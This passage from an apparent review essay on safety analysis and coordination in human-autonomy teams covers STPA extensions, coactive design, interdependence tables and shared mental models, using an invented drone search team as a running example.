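If n controllers each have m actions, there are 2ⁿᵐ combinations of acting and not acting. Four controllers with three actions each therefore produce 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which is too many to go through in a review meeting. In *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin handles this with an algorithm that works with abstractions and automates part of the search.

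The drone example shows both the benefit and the risk of abstraction. If the analyst first asks only whether *anyone* takes each action, the sixteen combinations shrink to four cases. Three actions would give eight cases, however many controllers there were. In the two cases where nobody recalls the drone, its battery goes flat. In the case where somebody recalls it but nobody replaces it, the patch is left unwatched. The fourth case, in which somebody recalls the drone and somebody replaces it, appears safe, but it contains nine of the original combinations, and in three of them two drones are converging on one spot. To find these, the analyst has to ask who does what within that case. Neogi and colleagues likewise point out that refining the cases with the nine dynamics exposes unsafe combinations that the abstraction would have hidden.

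### A gap, an overlap and a bad handover

Kopeikin's procedure looks for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority. The search team can have all of them.

The gap is the one that leaves the patch unwatched: the program recalls drone 2 and nobody sends a replacement. The operator and the program could each send another drone, but neither has the job of doing so. The cure is to give the job to the member who learns of the low battery first:

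*When a drone on watch runs low, the program must send a replacement early enough to arrive before the first drone leaves. If it has none to send, it must alert the operator at once and mark the patch as unwatched.*

This fix makes an overlap more likely. The operator sees the battery warning too and sends drone 3, while the program, following its new rule, sends drone 1. Both arrive at the same height, and two strips of ground have lost their drone instead of one. So the team needs a second constraint:

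*The system must accept only one replacement for each watch, and must show the operator and the program which drone is coming.*

A constraint changes what one controller does, which moves the team to a different column or row of the table. Designers therefore have to check the table again after every change.

The bad handover involves timing. The operator has been flying drone 3 by hand and presses "release" just as it passes behind a ridge. The program takes the drone back onto its list and plans a route for it. The drone's autopilot never receives the release, so it hovers and waits for the operator. The operator believes the program has the drone, as does the program, and the battery drains while no one is flying it. A constraint for this case has to include the controller that both of them forgot:

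*A handover takes effect only when the drone's autopilot has confirmed it to both sides. Until then the operator keeps authority, and the display must show this.*

The mismatch remains because the program decides on the recall but the operator is responsible for the search. Neogi and colleagues point out that when one member has the authority and another has the responsibility, the responsible one has to monitor the other, which is extra work. Adding the constraint "the operator must monitor the program's recalls" is not enough on its own.

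They describe a simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State which suggests that such a rule may be of little use. The group modelled a day of drone deliveries with five vehicles and 60 flights. One vehicle had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough charge to finish a flight. No kind of monitoring the group tried detected the degraded battery perfectly. Accuracy varied with who held which information and when they checked, and checking added to everyone's workload. When work piled up, the simulated agents put off their checks until it was too late. The size of the effect may not carry over to people, but an operator with three video feeds could plausibly put off checks in the same way.

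### STPA-Coordination and the Norwegian drone course

Kip Johnson presented an earlier extension, STPA-Coordination, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017). Johnson argued that when decision-makers depend on one another, safety comes partly from how well they coordinate, and that existing methods gave analysts little help in examining this. STPA-Coordination adds steps to STPA to find how flawed coordination could produce an unsafe command. The analyst works through four general cases of flawed coordination and nine coordination elements, including authority, communication, feedback, predictability and common understanding.

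An analyst would find the unwatched patch differently with each extension. With STPA-Teaming, the analyst lists the combinations of recall and replacement, identifies the bad one, and then works out how it could happen. With STPA-Coordination, the analyst would treat the operator and the program as interdependent and check each element of their coordination for problems. They might find that a recall notice was lost among other notices when checking communication, and that nobody has the job of sending a replacement when checking authority. Listing combinations is better for finding cases that no one has imagined. Checking the elements is quicker and easier to explain to the crew, but it depends more on the analyst's judgement.

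*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to human-autonomy teams. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Rune Stensrud and three colleagues at Norway's defence research establishment then used the method to analyse how trainees on the establishment's Valkyrie programme learned to fly up to three drones at once.

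The five-day course consists of a day and a half in the classroom, one day in a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees alternate between mission operator, who assigns tasks and monitors the scene, and vehicle operator, who handles launches, landings and batteries. The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. They concentrated on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts ended one session early, and the trainees completed the other under low cloud and in poor visibility.

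Trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a peer's suggestion, particularly while swapping roles, and this delayed tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" worked but sometimes came so often that trainees missed cues or responded late. The drones' fallback behaviour was reliable when a link dropped or a battery ran low, but the trainees were unsure which sensor the system would prioritise and whether a drone would continue its task. Most of these problems involved several coordination elements at once. The researchers recommended displays that make task status and command authority clearer, scenario-based training, and stronger fail-safe software.

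The uncertainty about the fallback behaviour is the most useful of these findings. No reliability test would have recorded a fault, because the machine did the right thing, but the people working beside it could not predict what it would do.

Stensrud and colleagues go much further, claiming that the resulting constraints and training "directly improved" predictability, clarity of authority and alignment between people and machines. But they do not report the number of trainees, a comparison group, or measurements from before and after the changes. They also say the method achieved a completeness that "ad-hoc methods" could not, but they did not try an ad hoc method. An experienced instructor with the same notes might well have listed the same three problems. The study shows that people can apply STPA-Coordination to a working course and get sensible recommendations from it.

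### Functions, networks and decision loops

Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) divides the team differently, starting from ordinary work that goes well. The analyst lists functions such as "fly a strip" or "judge the video" and describes each by six aspects: input, output, preconditions, resources, control and time. The analyst then looks for normal variations that could add up. For example, an operator may normally take two minutes to judge a video clip, and a program may normally reassign strips every minute. Together, these mean that the operator is always judging ground that the drone has already left.

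Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) describes a team as three linked networks: the tasks, the members who communicate, and the information they use. For the search team, the information network would include "ground the camera could see" but no link from it to the map, which is the fault behind the unseen gully.

In *Teaming with industrial cobots*, Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues applied STAMP, FRAM and EAST to one collaborative robot, a machine that works beside people without a fence. They found that robot safety had concentrated on speed, kinetic energy and keeping people at a distance, and concluded that each method adds something to this. A single demonstration shows that the methods can be applied to such a robot, but not which of them finds the most problems. For a designer, STPA's results translate most directly into requirements, because every unsafe command can be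 restated as a constraint that rules it out. FRAM has the advantage where the real work has drifted from the written procedure.

All of these methods predate current AI systems, and none helps much with the particular ways these systems fail. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, try to address this. They build on earlier diagrams by LaMonica and colleagues, in which the person and the machine each run their own loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The analyst draws the two loops side by side and marks each point where one passes something to the other. The analyst then applies a general list of failures to each of these points, adapts it to the case, and traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

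The general list has two parts. For the person, the question is whether they use the machine's output as its designers intended, or misuse, abuse or ignore it. For the machine there are six questions:

- **Accuracy:** how likely is an acceptable response?
- **Bias:** is there a pattern in the unacceptable ones?
- **Variability:** does the same input always give the same response?
- **Stability:** does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
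- **Uncertainty:** how does the system treat doubtful inputs, and does it report how confident it is?
- **Robustness:** does performance fall off gently near the edge of what the system was built for?

The worked example is an invented AI assistant that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If a controller cannot make sense of a recommendation in time, they either learn to ignore the assistant or follow it without understanding. The cause may be unfamiliar data or an order that keeps changing when the input changes slightly. The search program could have this second fault if it redivided the strips every time a battery reading flickered. One remedy is hysteresis, a rule that the output changes only after the input has moved by a set amount.

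These are good questions, and an STPA analyst could use them unchanged in the fourth step, when looking for reasons why a machine might give a bad command. Used alone, the approach can miss a message that nobody thought to include, because it starts from the arrows between the two loops and such a message has no arrow. In the case of the unwatched patch, the failure was an action that neither side took. STPA covers this because the analyst first considers, for each command, the case where it is not given. Larwood and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive, and they have not tested it against any other method.

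### Do such analyses find more hazards or prevent losses?

Leveson and Thomas make the boldest claim, that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, usually involving software or accidents in which nothing had failed. They report that in some cases the system had already had an accident the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found its cause. They also say STPA took less time and money. This evidence is weaker than it would be from a neutral party, because Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and their handbook leaves out most references and points readers to workshop presentations.

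The comparisons made for the team extensions have the same weakness. Johnson compared STPA-Coordination with an official hazard analysis for bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil airspace, and applied a companion method to a 2003 friendly-fire accident involving the Patriot missile system. Both analyses produced insights missing from the official documents. Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a crewed aircraft working with uncrewed ones and found causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. Leveson supervised both Johnson's and Kopeikin's theses. In each case the new method was applied after the existing analysis, and a motivated analyst who looks again will usually find something, whatever the method.

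The US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored the most substantial evaluation, Thomas and Van Houdt's *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024). About 20 of the agency's experts took part, along with others from NASA and from European, Brazilian and international aviation bodies. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. The organisers then compared the results with problems that had come up in service, which neither the participants nor the original teams had known about. The participants found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked.

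That design is better than the others because the answer was hidden and came from real events. But much of the rest of the report consists of opinion surveys. Most participants believed that STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but they made this judgement years after two crashes had made those problems famous. The exercises were small, and nobody ran a full certification project. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook. Thomas and Van Houdt add that a project needs a facilitator, typically with years of experience leading large STPA projects, so an ordinary design team may get less out of the method.

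Finding more hazards and requirements also doesn't necessarily make a system safer. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in British airspace, identified 317 unsafe control actions. The analysts took only the 110 with the highest priority into the fourth step, which produced 377 causal factors and 432 requirements. They reduced the requirements to 124 distinct ones of high priority, 56 of which pointed to gaps in existing regulations, policies or procedures. Those 56 are useful to a regulator, but the other 207 unsafe control actions never reached the fourth step. Because STPA does not produce probabilities, the analysts had to add a separate method to rank the actions.

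A fair test would give two groups of equally experienced engineers the same systems and the same number of hours. One group would use STPA-Teaming and the other an established method such as fault trees. The systems would have had later accidents that the engineers do not know about. Researchers would then count how many of the real causes each group found and how many of its warnings proved unfounded. None of the studies of the team extensions comes close to this.

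It is even harder to establish whether the analyses prevent losses, because serious accidents are rare and a company that adopts STPA usually changes other things as well. None of this work reports a drop in accidents, so the case for prevention rests on the argument that the method finds flaws while they are still cheap to fix, and that some of those flaws would have hurt someone. The argument is reasonable, and the flaws that the aviation experts found give it some support.

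Neogi and colleagues state that no design process will ever identify every hazard in a complex, changing system. They cite a study of major incidents in which pilots had prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction and had to work out a response themselves. This is a reason for the search team to keep the operator's right to fly a drone by hand. Removing that right would eliminate both the overlap and the bad handover and make the table of combinations much simpler, but the team would lose its best defence against whatever the table left out.

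## How do people and machines depend on each other in joint work?

Whereas hazard analysts start from commands that could do harm, Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues start from what each team member cannot do alone or could do better with help. They then work out what the machine must show its partner and what it must accept in return. (This is not the Johnson who developed STPA-Coordination.) Their account shares the word "interdependence" with Lawless's theory but, unlike that theory, includes a procedure designers can follow.

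### Joint activity and its dependencies

The linguist Herbert Clark developed the idea of joint activity to explain conversation. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, extended it to relay races, driving in traffic and football coaching. They call an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are working in parallel rather than jointly, as are two researchers who each write half a paper and join the halves at the end.

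Malone and Crowston (1994), in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination*, define coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so activities that don't depend on each other need no coordination. Because the definition is based on activities, it covers computers as well as people. They match kinds of dependency with ways of managing them. In the search for the walker, the drones are a shared resource, which the team could allocate by priority or by the operator's decision. The operator cannot judge a video until a drone has taken it, but can be notified when it is ready. A replacement drone has to arrive before the first one leaves, so the team needs a schedule.

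Klein and colleagues object that this definition leaves out conflicts between goals. That is a little unfair, since Malone and Crowston count "political processes" among the ways of managing dependencies between people whose interests conflict. The objection still matters, because a schedule cannot resolve such conflicts. When the program recalls a drone to save it and the operator wants the warm patch watched, somebody has to decide which goal takes priority.

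*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) explains dependence in terms of capacity, meaning the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a team member needs to do an activity competently alone. A member who lacks some of these depends on others. The paper defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships through which members manage their dependencies.

Some of these relationships are required. The program cannot tell when the ground party will reach the warm patch, so somebody must supply the time. Others are optional, because each member could manage alone, but the team does better if they help each other. For example, one member might say "I'm running late" or "It has started to rain." Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle optional interdependence.

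Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues' *RT4T* (2015), a workshop paper, offers some evidence that people working together want updates they could do without. Twelve people, in teams of two to eight, collected coloured blocks from simulated rooms and delivered them in a given order. Each player could see only the room they were in, and they could talk freely. About 60% of what they told one another concerned progress or the location of blocks, although they could have finished the task without either. The share grew as the required order became more complex. The paper does not report whether teams that exchanged more of these updates finished sooner. The players were also talking to other people, so it is a guess that they would want the same updates from a machine.

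Meeting one dependency often creates another. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a blind person who relies on a guide dog to get around safely then needs a way to control where the dog goes. Likewise, an operator who leaves the batteries to the program then needs a way to find out about recalls.

### Common ground and the basic compact

Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. It lets a relay runner say "stick" instead of explaining that the baton is coming and the next runner should reach back for it. Klein and colleagues divide it into what the parties bring with them, what has happened since they started, and the current state of the work. They stress that common ground is a process, because people keep testing, updating and repairing it.

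*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes the effort it can take to confirm that a teammate has noticed something. During an Army exercise, a critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a member of staff had noticed it, and telephoned to make sure.

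People do the work of coordination because they have agreed, usually without saying so, to support it. Klein and his co-authors call this agreement the basic compact. Parties to it relax some of their own short-term goals, repair misunderstandings, and give notice before they drop out. They illustrate the compact with a convoy, an example from Cohen and Levesque. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would alone and avoid leaving him behind at traffic lights. If she changes her mind about leading, she has to tell Bob. If the two had arranged the convoy only through a third person and Alice took a few side streets, Bob might decide she was lost and turn off. She would then have to circle back and look for him.

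The program that recalled the drone from the warm patch broke the compact in this sense. It left a joint watch and posted a notice, but it was not designed to check that the operator had seen the notice.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two features that designers must build into such machines from the beginning. Users need to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and they need to be able to redirect it smoothly. Johnson and colleagues separate out prediction, which gives three supports for interdependence:

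- *Observability* means making the relevant parts of one's status, and of one's knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings, available to others.
- *Predictability* means acting regularly enough that others can rely on one's actions when they plan their own.
- *Directability* means being able to direct others and to take direction from them. A warning or a suggestion counts, as well as an order.

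All three apply to both the person and the machine. For example, if an operator takes manual control of a drone without signaling the program, the program cannot observe what the operator is doing and may plan a route through the same airspace.

Johnson and colleagues find the same needs in a field study by Kristen Stubbs and others, in which scientists remotely directed a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they struggled to work out what had gone wrong. They also wondered why it had made certain decisions, some of which they could not override.

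More support is not always better, because a screen that displays everything hides what matters. The designer's aim is to provide enough of each support for the relationships the team needs. The supports can also conflict. Klein, Woods and colleagues point out that a machine that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict. They also doubt the usual remedy for silent automation, an alarm at a fixed threshold, because in practice it tends to go off too early or too late.

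### The interdependence analysis table

Johnson and colleagues call designing around these relationships coactive design. Its main tool is the interdependence analysis table. The designer splits the task into subtasks and lists the capacities each one requires, then lists the possible arrangements of who does the subtask and who might assist. In each arrangement, the designer gives every member a colour, whose meaning depends on whether that member is doing the subtask or assisting.

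| Colour | Member doing the subtask | Member assisting |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Three rows for the search team might look like this:

| Subtask | Capacity needed | Program does it | Operator assists | Operator does it | Program assists |
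|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a drone over the warm patch until the ground party arrives | Battery forecasts, the party's arrival time | Orange | Orange | Yellow | Yellow |
| Decide whether a strip has been searched | Knowledge of which ground the camera saw | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Route three drones around high ground | A terrain map, fast calculation | Green | Green | Orange | Orange |

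In the first row, the program can forecast the batteries but has no arrival time, which the operator can get by radio. The operator could also run the watch by hand, but might miss a battery warning while judging video. In the second row, the program relies on where the drone flew, so it missed the gully. The operator might notice the rock in the way, but cannot watch three videos at once. The program needs no help with the routes, although the operator could prevent a wasted flight by marking a valley filled with fog.

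The designer uses the ratings to work out who needs to observe, predict and direct what. Suppose the program does all three subtasks and the operator assists. For the watch, the operator needs a display of which drone is over the patch and how long its battery will last, a warning that always comes the same number of minutes before a recall, and a place to enter the party's arrival time. For the strips, the operator needs to see which ground the camera missed and be able to mark it as unsearched, and the program should prompt the operator about doubtful strips before it sends the drones elsewhere. A designer short of time could leave out the fog marker, which is optional.

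This step of the method is modeled on a robot that Terrence Fong designed in 2001. The robot could avoid obstacles, but it was unreliable at judging whether it could drive over them. When it was uncertain, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. If no answer came in time, it decided for itself.

After choosing the features, the designer has to go through the table again, because each feature may disturb another relationship. For instance, questions about doubtful strips would give the operator more notices to read, and the operator already lost the recall among the existing ones.

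The interdependence table compares the abilities of people and machines, as Fitts's lists did, but it does not require the designer to assign each function to one or the other. It shares some of the lists' weakness, because abilities can change with conditions, and the operator's rating for judging strips might change from yellow to orange at dusk. The table also deals with one subtask at a time, so it would probably miss the double replacement that STPA-Teaming exposed. But it does show where help would be useful even if its absence causes no hazard.

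### More autonomy in a block-collecting game

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, tested what happens when a machine gains autonomy without added support for interdependence. They used a two-player version of the block game with nine rooms, in which a person and a software agent each controlled a figure on the screen. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in their current room. The agent made no mistakes in its assigned tasks, but it reported only that it had finished one.

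Twenty-four students at Delft played under four conditions:

1. The person ordered every step, such as "go to room" and "pick up block".
2. The person gave commands that combined several steps.
3. The person told the agent to find or deliver a colour, and the agent chose which rooms to search.
4. The person told the agent to achieve the goal, and it did everything else, including choosing which block to fetch.

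As the agent's autonomy grew, the students found it less demanding to work with but were less aware of what it was doing and would do next. Both effects were statistically significant. Average completion times fell and then rose, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a mistake such as both players fetching the same colour added about 30 seconds.

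They add that for 83% of the students, the most autonomous agent did not give the fastest time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if autonomy had made no difference, each of the four conditions would have been fastest for about a quarter of the students, and the figure would have been about 75%.

The evidence on coordination is stronger. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often in the fourth condition than in any other, and almost all the time that both players spent holding the same colour was also in that condition. The players lost ten blocks, five in the fourth condition and three in the first, but ten is too few to say much. When asked which team had performed best, 63% of the students chose the third condition and 17% the fourth. One student liked the third because it was "automatic, but still have control".

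More autonomy made the partners get in each other's way without making the team measurably faster or slower. The experiment cannot show that support for interdependence would have prevented this, because it had no condition in which the fully autonomous agent told its partner which block it was fetching. That condition would have separated the effect of the agent's autonomy from the effect of not sharing this information.

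### The Virtual Robotics Challenge

Johnson and colleagues had a chance to use the whole method in 2013, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the first phase of its Robotics Challenge in simulation. Twenty-six teams from eight countries each had to get a humanoid robot to cross rough ground, drive a car, and connect a hose to a tap. DARPA delayed the signals by at least half a second and limited the data teams could send, partly to encourage autonomous solutions. The team from Johnson's institute, the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, accepted the penalty for using more data and designed for joint work instead.

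Johnson and colleagues describe how the table guided their choices for the hose. The operator could easily recognise the hose on video, so the team wrote no software to recognise it. The operator dragged a virtual hose onto the real one on the screen, and the robot planned its movements from there. But an operator acting half a second late could not stop the robot from falling, so the team put a great deal of work into a reliable walking program.

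Their attempt to automate the grasp best illustrates the theory. They first recorded a successful grasp as a script and had the robot replay it. This often failed because the robot could not verify its grip and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. They then had the script pause at each step and display the next movement. The operator could see a failure coming, but could only abort and start again. The script became useful when the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

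In the five hose runs of the competition, the operator used 50 scripts, and half of them ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time. The operator moved the robot's arms almost entirely by dragging virtual arms on the screen, but the remaining 1% of commands, which set individual joints, saved three of the five runs.

The team came first with 52 points out of 60, ahead of Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39. It is hard to say how much of that lead came from the method, because its inventors were also its users and the teams differed in skill and software. Johnson and colleagues say that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without it. The eight recoveries are better evidence than the score because they show directly how much the operator's ability to step in helped.

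### Teammate or tool?

Johnson and colleagues want robots to behave less like tools and more like teammates. This is difficult because the first criterion for joint activity is that the parties intend to work together. Klein, Woods and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the compact people make with one another. They thought some future machines might join a team as a young child or a novice does, taking words too literally and missing nuance. Language models have made that description look dated, but their fluency does not show whether they are committed to anything.

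Much of the compact is behaviour that designers can build into a program. The program can give notice before it leaves a watch, confirm an order and report that it cannot do its part. As long as it does these things reliably, the operator loses little if the program has no intention behind them. The lack of intention would matter in a case that nobody foresaw. If the usual warning failed to get through, a committed human partner would look for another way to reach the operator, but a program might do so only if its design or training had prepared it to.

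Critics worry more about how the word "teammate" affects designers and users. SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* reports an argument by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who cites the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. He argues that the metaphor seems to encourage designers to imitate human abilities instead of using computers' enormous databases, superhuman sensors and powerful effectors. For example, a designer of the search program might give it a friendly voice when the operator needs a better map. The article also quotes Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, who warns that people tend to misuse human-like robots that they treat as peers.

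Sarkar (2023) argues that the related word "collaboration" hides the people whose labour goes into AI systems, many of them in the Global South, and gives the credit to the machine. This objection does not depend on whether the word leads to good designs.

Coactive design is a fair answer to Shneiderman's worry, though not to Sarkar's. The Florida team gave its operator aids that no human teammate offers, rather than imitating a human partner. The operator could view the scene from any angle in a three-dimensional model, and the virtual arms turned red when the robot could not reach a position. But Shneiderman could call these the features of a very good tool without any change to the design. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the whole debate "quite sterile" and propose the term "sidekick" instead, though a new term seems unlikely to end the debate.

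Lyons and colleagues defend calling machines "teammates" on psychological grounds. They argue that close cooperation with a machine draws on social habits that people evolved while foraging and fighting in groups, and that these habits make joint action more fluid. As one example of what such teams can achieve, they cite novice chess players who beat masters by working with a computer, but a chess program is clearly a tool. They also cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a program's proposals to re-route a drone when they could see the reasons for them. That result supports observability whether or not one calls the program a teammate, and compliance is good only when the new route is good.

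People's sense of being in a team depends on more than the machine's autonomy. In *Is it me or is it us*, a preregistered experiment, 94 participants worked with agents that had no autonomy, partial autonomy or high autonomy. Their comments suggested that once an agent had partial autonomy, collaboration and human-like cues did more than further autonomy to make it seem like a team member. The role of collaboration fits the view of Lyons and colleagues, while the role of human-like cues fits the critics' view, since a designer can add a face or a voice without making the program better at its job. Researchers could test the practical side of the dispute by introducing the same program to some operators as a teammate and to others as a tool, and counting how many of its mistakes each group caught.

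## Do people and machines need shared mental models?

Some definitions of a human-autonomy team require its members to have a shared mental model, meaning compatible knowledge of the task and team that lets each member predict what the others will do. The good regulator theorem does not imply that members' models must agree, so the case for sharing has to rest on evidence. The evidence suggests that people and machines need the same correct answers to the questions their actions depend on, but there is much less evidence that they need to share anything more.

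### Task models, team models and situation awareness

The psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse gave the idea its standard form in 1993, in work on how expert teams make decisions. Such teams often coordinate with few words. The explanation on offer was that members hold similar knowledge in memory and so form the same expectations about what comes next. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, list the four models that make up this knowledge. In the search for the missing walker, they might contain the following:

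- **Equipment model:** a drone's camera cannot see through rock.
- **Task model:** a strip counts as searched only when a camera has seen all of it.
- **Team interaction model:** the program must ask before it sends a drone down for a closer look.
- **Team member model:** the operator is slow to read notices while judging video.

Later researchers usually merge the first two into a task model and the last two into a team model. Team models are less stable because they depend on who the members are. An operator who receives a new version of the fleet-control program keeps most of the task model but may have to relearn how the program behaves.

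Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator's mental model might include the rule that drones come home when their batteries fall to 20%. Knowing that drone 2 is at 24% and will leave in three minutes is situation awareness. A team has good situation awareness when each member has the information their own job requires at that moment. Members need to share only some of this information. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) defines shared situation awareness as a common understanding of the information that every teammate's goals require. For example, the operator and the program both need drone 2's battery level, but only the drone's autopilot needs its motor speeds.

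A team can have good mental models but poor awareness of the current situation. The operator who missed the recall notice knew that drones leave when their batteries run low, but didn't know that this one had left. A better display might have helped, but more training would not have.

### What studies of human teams found

In 2010, Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus published a meta-analysis of 65 studies of team cognition, which includes shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what. Teams with better-developed team cognition tended to coordinate and perform better. These are correlations, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a team that works well together has more chances to learn how its members think.

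Most research on shared mental models concerns teams of people. In *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), Andrews, Lilly and colleagues accept that shared models are linked to performance in human teams, but find it unclear how the models differ when some members are machines, under what conditions they form, and how to measure them.

### Giving a machine its side of the model

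Researchers can interview an operator about the task, but it is less obvious what would count as a program's mental model. In a 2010 conceptual analysis, Catholijn Jonker, Birna van Riemsdijk and Bas Vermeulen treated a model as something that can answer questions. An analyst can then put the same questions to a person and a program and compare the answers, even though they store knowledge differently.

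In 2017, Matthias Scheutz, Scott DeLoach and Julie Adams proposed a computational framework for building the machine's side of a shared mental model. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as making goals, roles, capabilities and beliefs explicit. A search program that followed this approach might store entries such as "the operator wants the warm patch watched" and "the operator believes drone 2 is watching it".

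The program would also need rules for changing these entries. Suppose one rule changes the entry about the operator's belief only when the operator acknowledges a notice. If the program recalls drone 2 and the operator doesn't acknowledge the notice, the program's record of the drone shows it leaving, while its record of the operator's belief still shows the drone on watch. The program can detect the mismatch and repeat the notice.

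Lindley and colleagues caution that developers have often built such systems for specific tasks, known teams and controlled settings. Somebody has to decide beforehand which beliefs matter. If nobody had thought to represent which ground the camera could see, the program would still have marked the hidden gully as searched.

### Agreement and accuracy

The question-and-answer approach gives two separate measures. Put *n* questions to two members:

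sharedness = questions they answer alike / *n*

accuracy of one member = questions that member answers correctly / *n*

Suppose two pairs of teammates answer ten questions, each with one right answer. One pair agrees on eight answers, three of which are wrong. The other agrees on only six, all of which are right.

| | High-agreement pair | Low-agreement pair |
|---|---|---|
| Alike and right | 5 | 6 |
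| Alike and wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Answered differently | 2 | 4 |
| Sharedness | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average accuracy of the two members | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.8 |

The last row is a range because at most one member can be right when two answers differ. In the high-agreement pair, each member has five right answers from the questions they agree on, and the two disagreements can add at most two more between them, for a total of 10 to 12 out of 20. The low-agreement pair has 12 to 16, so it is at least as accurate as the high-agreement pair.

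The low-agreement pair can also find its mistakes more easily, because they all lie among the four questions on which its members disagree. Comparing answers would identify those questions, but it would not reveal the high-agreement pair's three shared errors.

The search team's two earlier failures differ in the same way. In one, the operator and the program wrongly agreed that the gully had been searched, and only new information about the camera's view could have exposed the error. In the other, they disagreed about whether a drone was watching the warm patch, so comparing their answers would have been enough to expose the problem.

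Sharedness depends heavily on which questions are asked. An analyst can raise it by adding easy ones, and two members who guess at yes-or-no questions will agree on about half of them. The fraction also counts a question about the drone's paint colour as much as one about its battery level. A useful test would set the questions before the exercise and give more weight to those where a mismatch could cause a loss.

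### Experiments with machine members

In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) compared three-member teams that included one or two machines with all-human teams. The teams worked in NeoCITIES, a simulated emergency service in which members must allocate scarce resources within a time limit. Team cognition developed similarly over repeated rounds in mixed and all-human teams, and communication sped up this development. Messages about actions and explicitly shared goals especially helped the mixed teams.

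People in the mixed teams nevertheless trusted their machine teammates less and perceived less team cognition. The similarity of their mental models followed no consistent pattern. People's impressions are therefore a risky measure of how much understanding they actually share.

Narayanan and Feigh tested the effect of giving a person an accurate team model. Eighty people recruited online, in four groups of 20, decided where to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city. Two software agents each suggested a location and supplied a condensed map of flooded and forbidden areas. Their suggestions were right half the time. For two groups, the agents processed the data the same way and produced identical maps, while for the other two, the maps could conflict. Only one group in each pair received an explanation of how the agents behaved and where their errors came from.

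When the maps were identical, the explanation made no measurable difference to decision quality (p = 0.84). When the maps conflicted, people *without* the explanation made better decisions on average (p < 0.01). Narayanan and Feigh attribute this to vigilance. The uninformed group consulted the information sources more often and took longer over each decision. The informed group agreed with the agents more often and reported less mental effort.

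Narayanan and Feigh still see a long-term benefit in the team model, because the informed group's scores in the conflict condition rose significantly over the 12 tasks, by about 1.03 percentage points per task. The uninformed group's scores rose by 0.57 points per task, which was not significant. But each estimate is uncertain by about 0.4 points, so the two rates could easily be the same. The informed group might overtake the uninformed group in a longer experiment, but it did not do so in this one.

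The condition with identical maps also shows a risk of machines sharing a model. On six of the 12 tasks, both agents supplied the same incorrect map, so the person had no correct version to compare it with. Conflicting maps were more work, but they showed that something needed checking.

*From Use to Oversight* (2026) reports a similar drawback in an experiment where 48 people wrote cover letters with an assistant that occasionally made ungrammatical suggestions. Some had read a description of what the assistant did, and others of how it worked. Those who had read how it worked understood the assistant better and found it more usable, but they left more grammatical errors in their letters. Designers who teach operators how a program works should therefore also count how many of the program's mistakes the operators catch.

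### Learning when the machine is wrong

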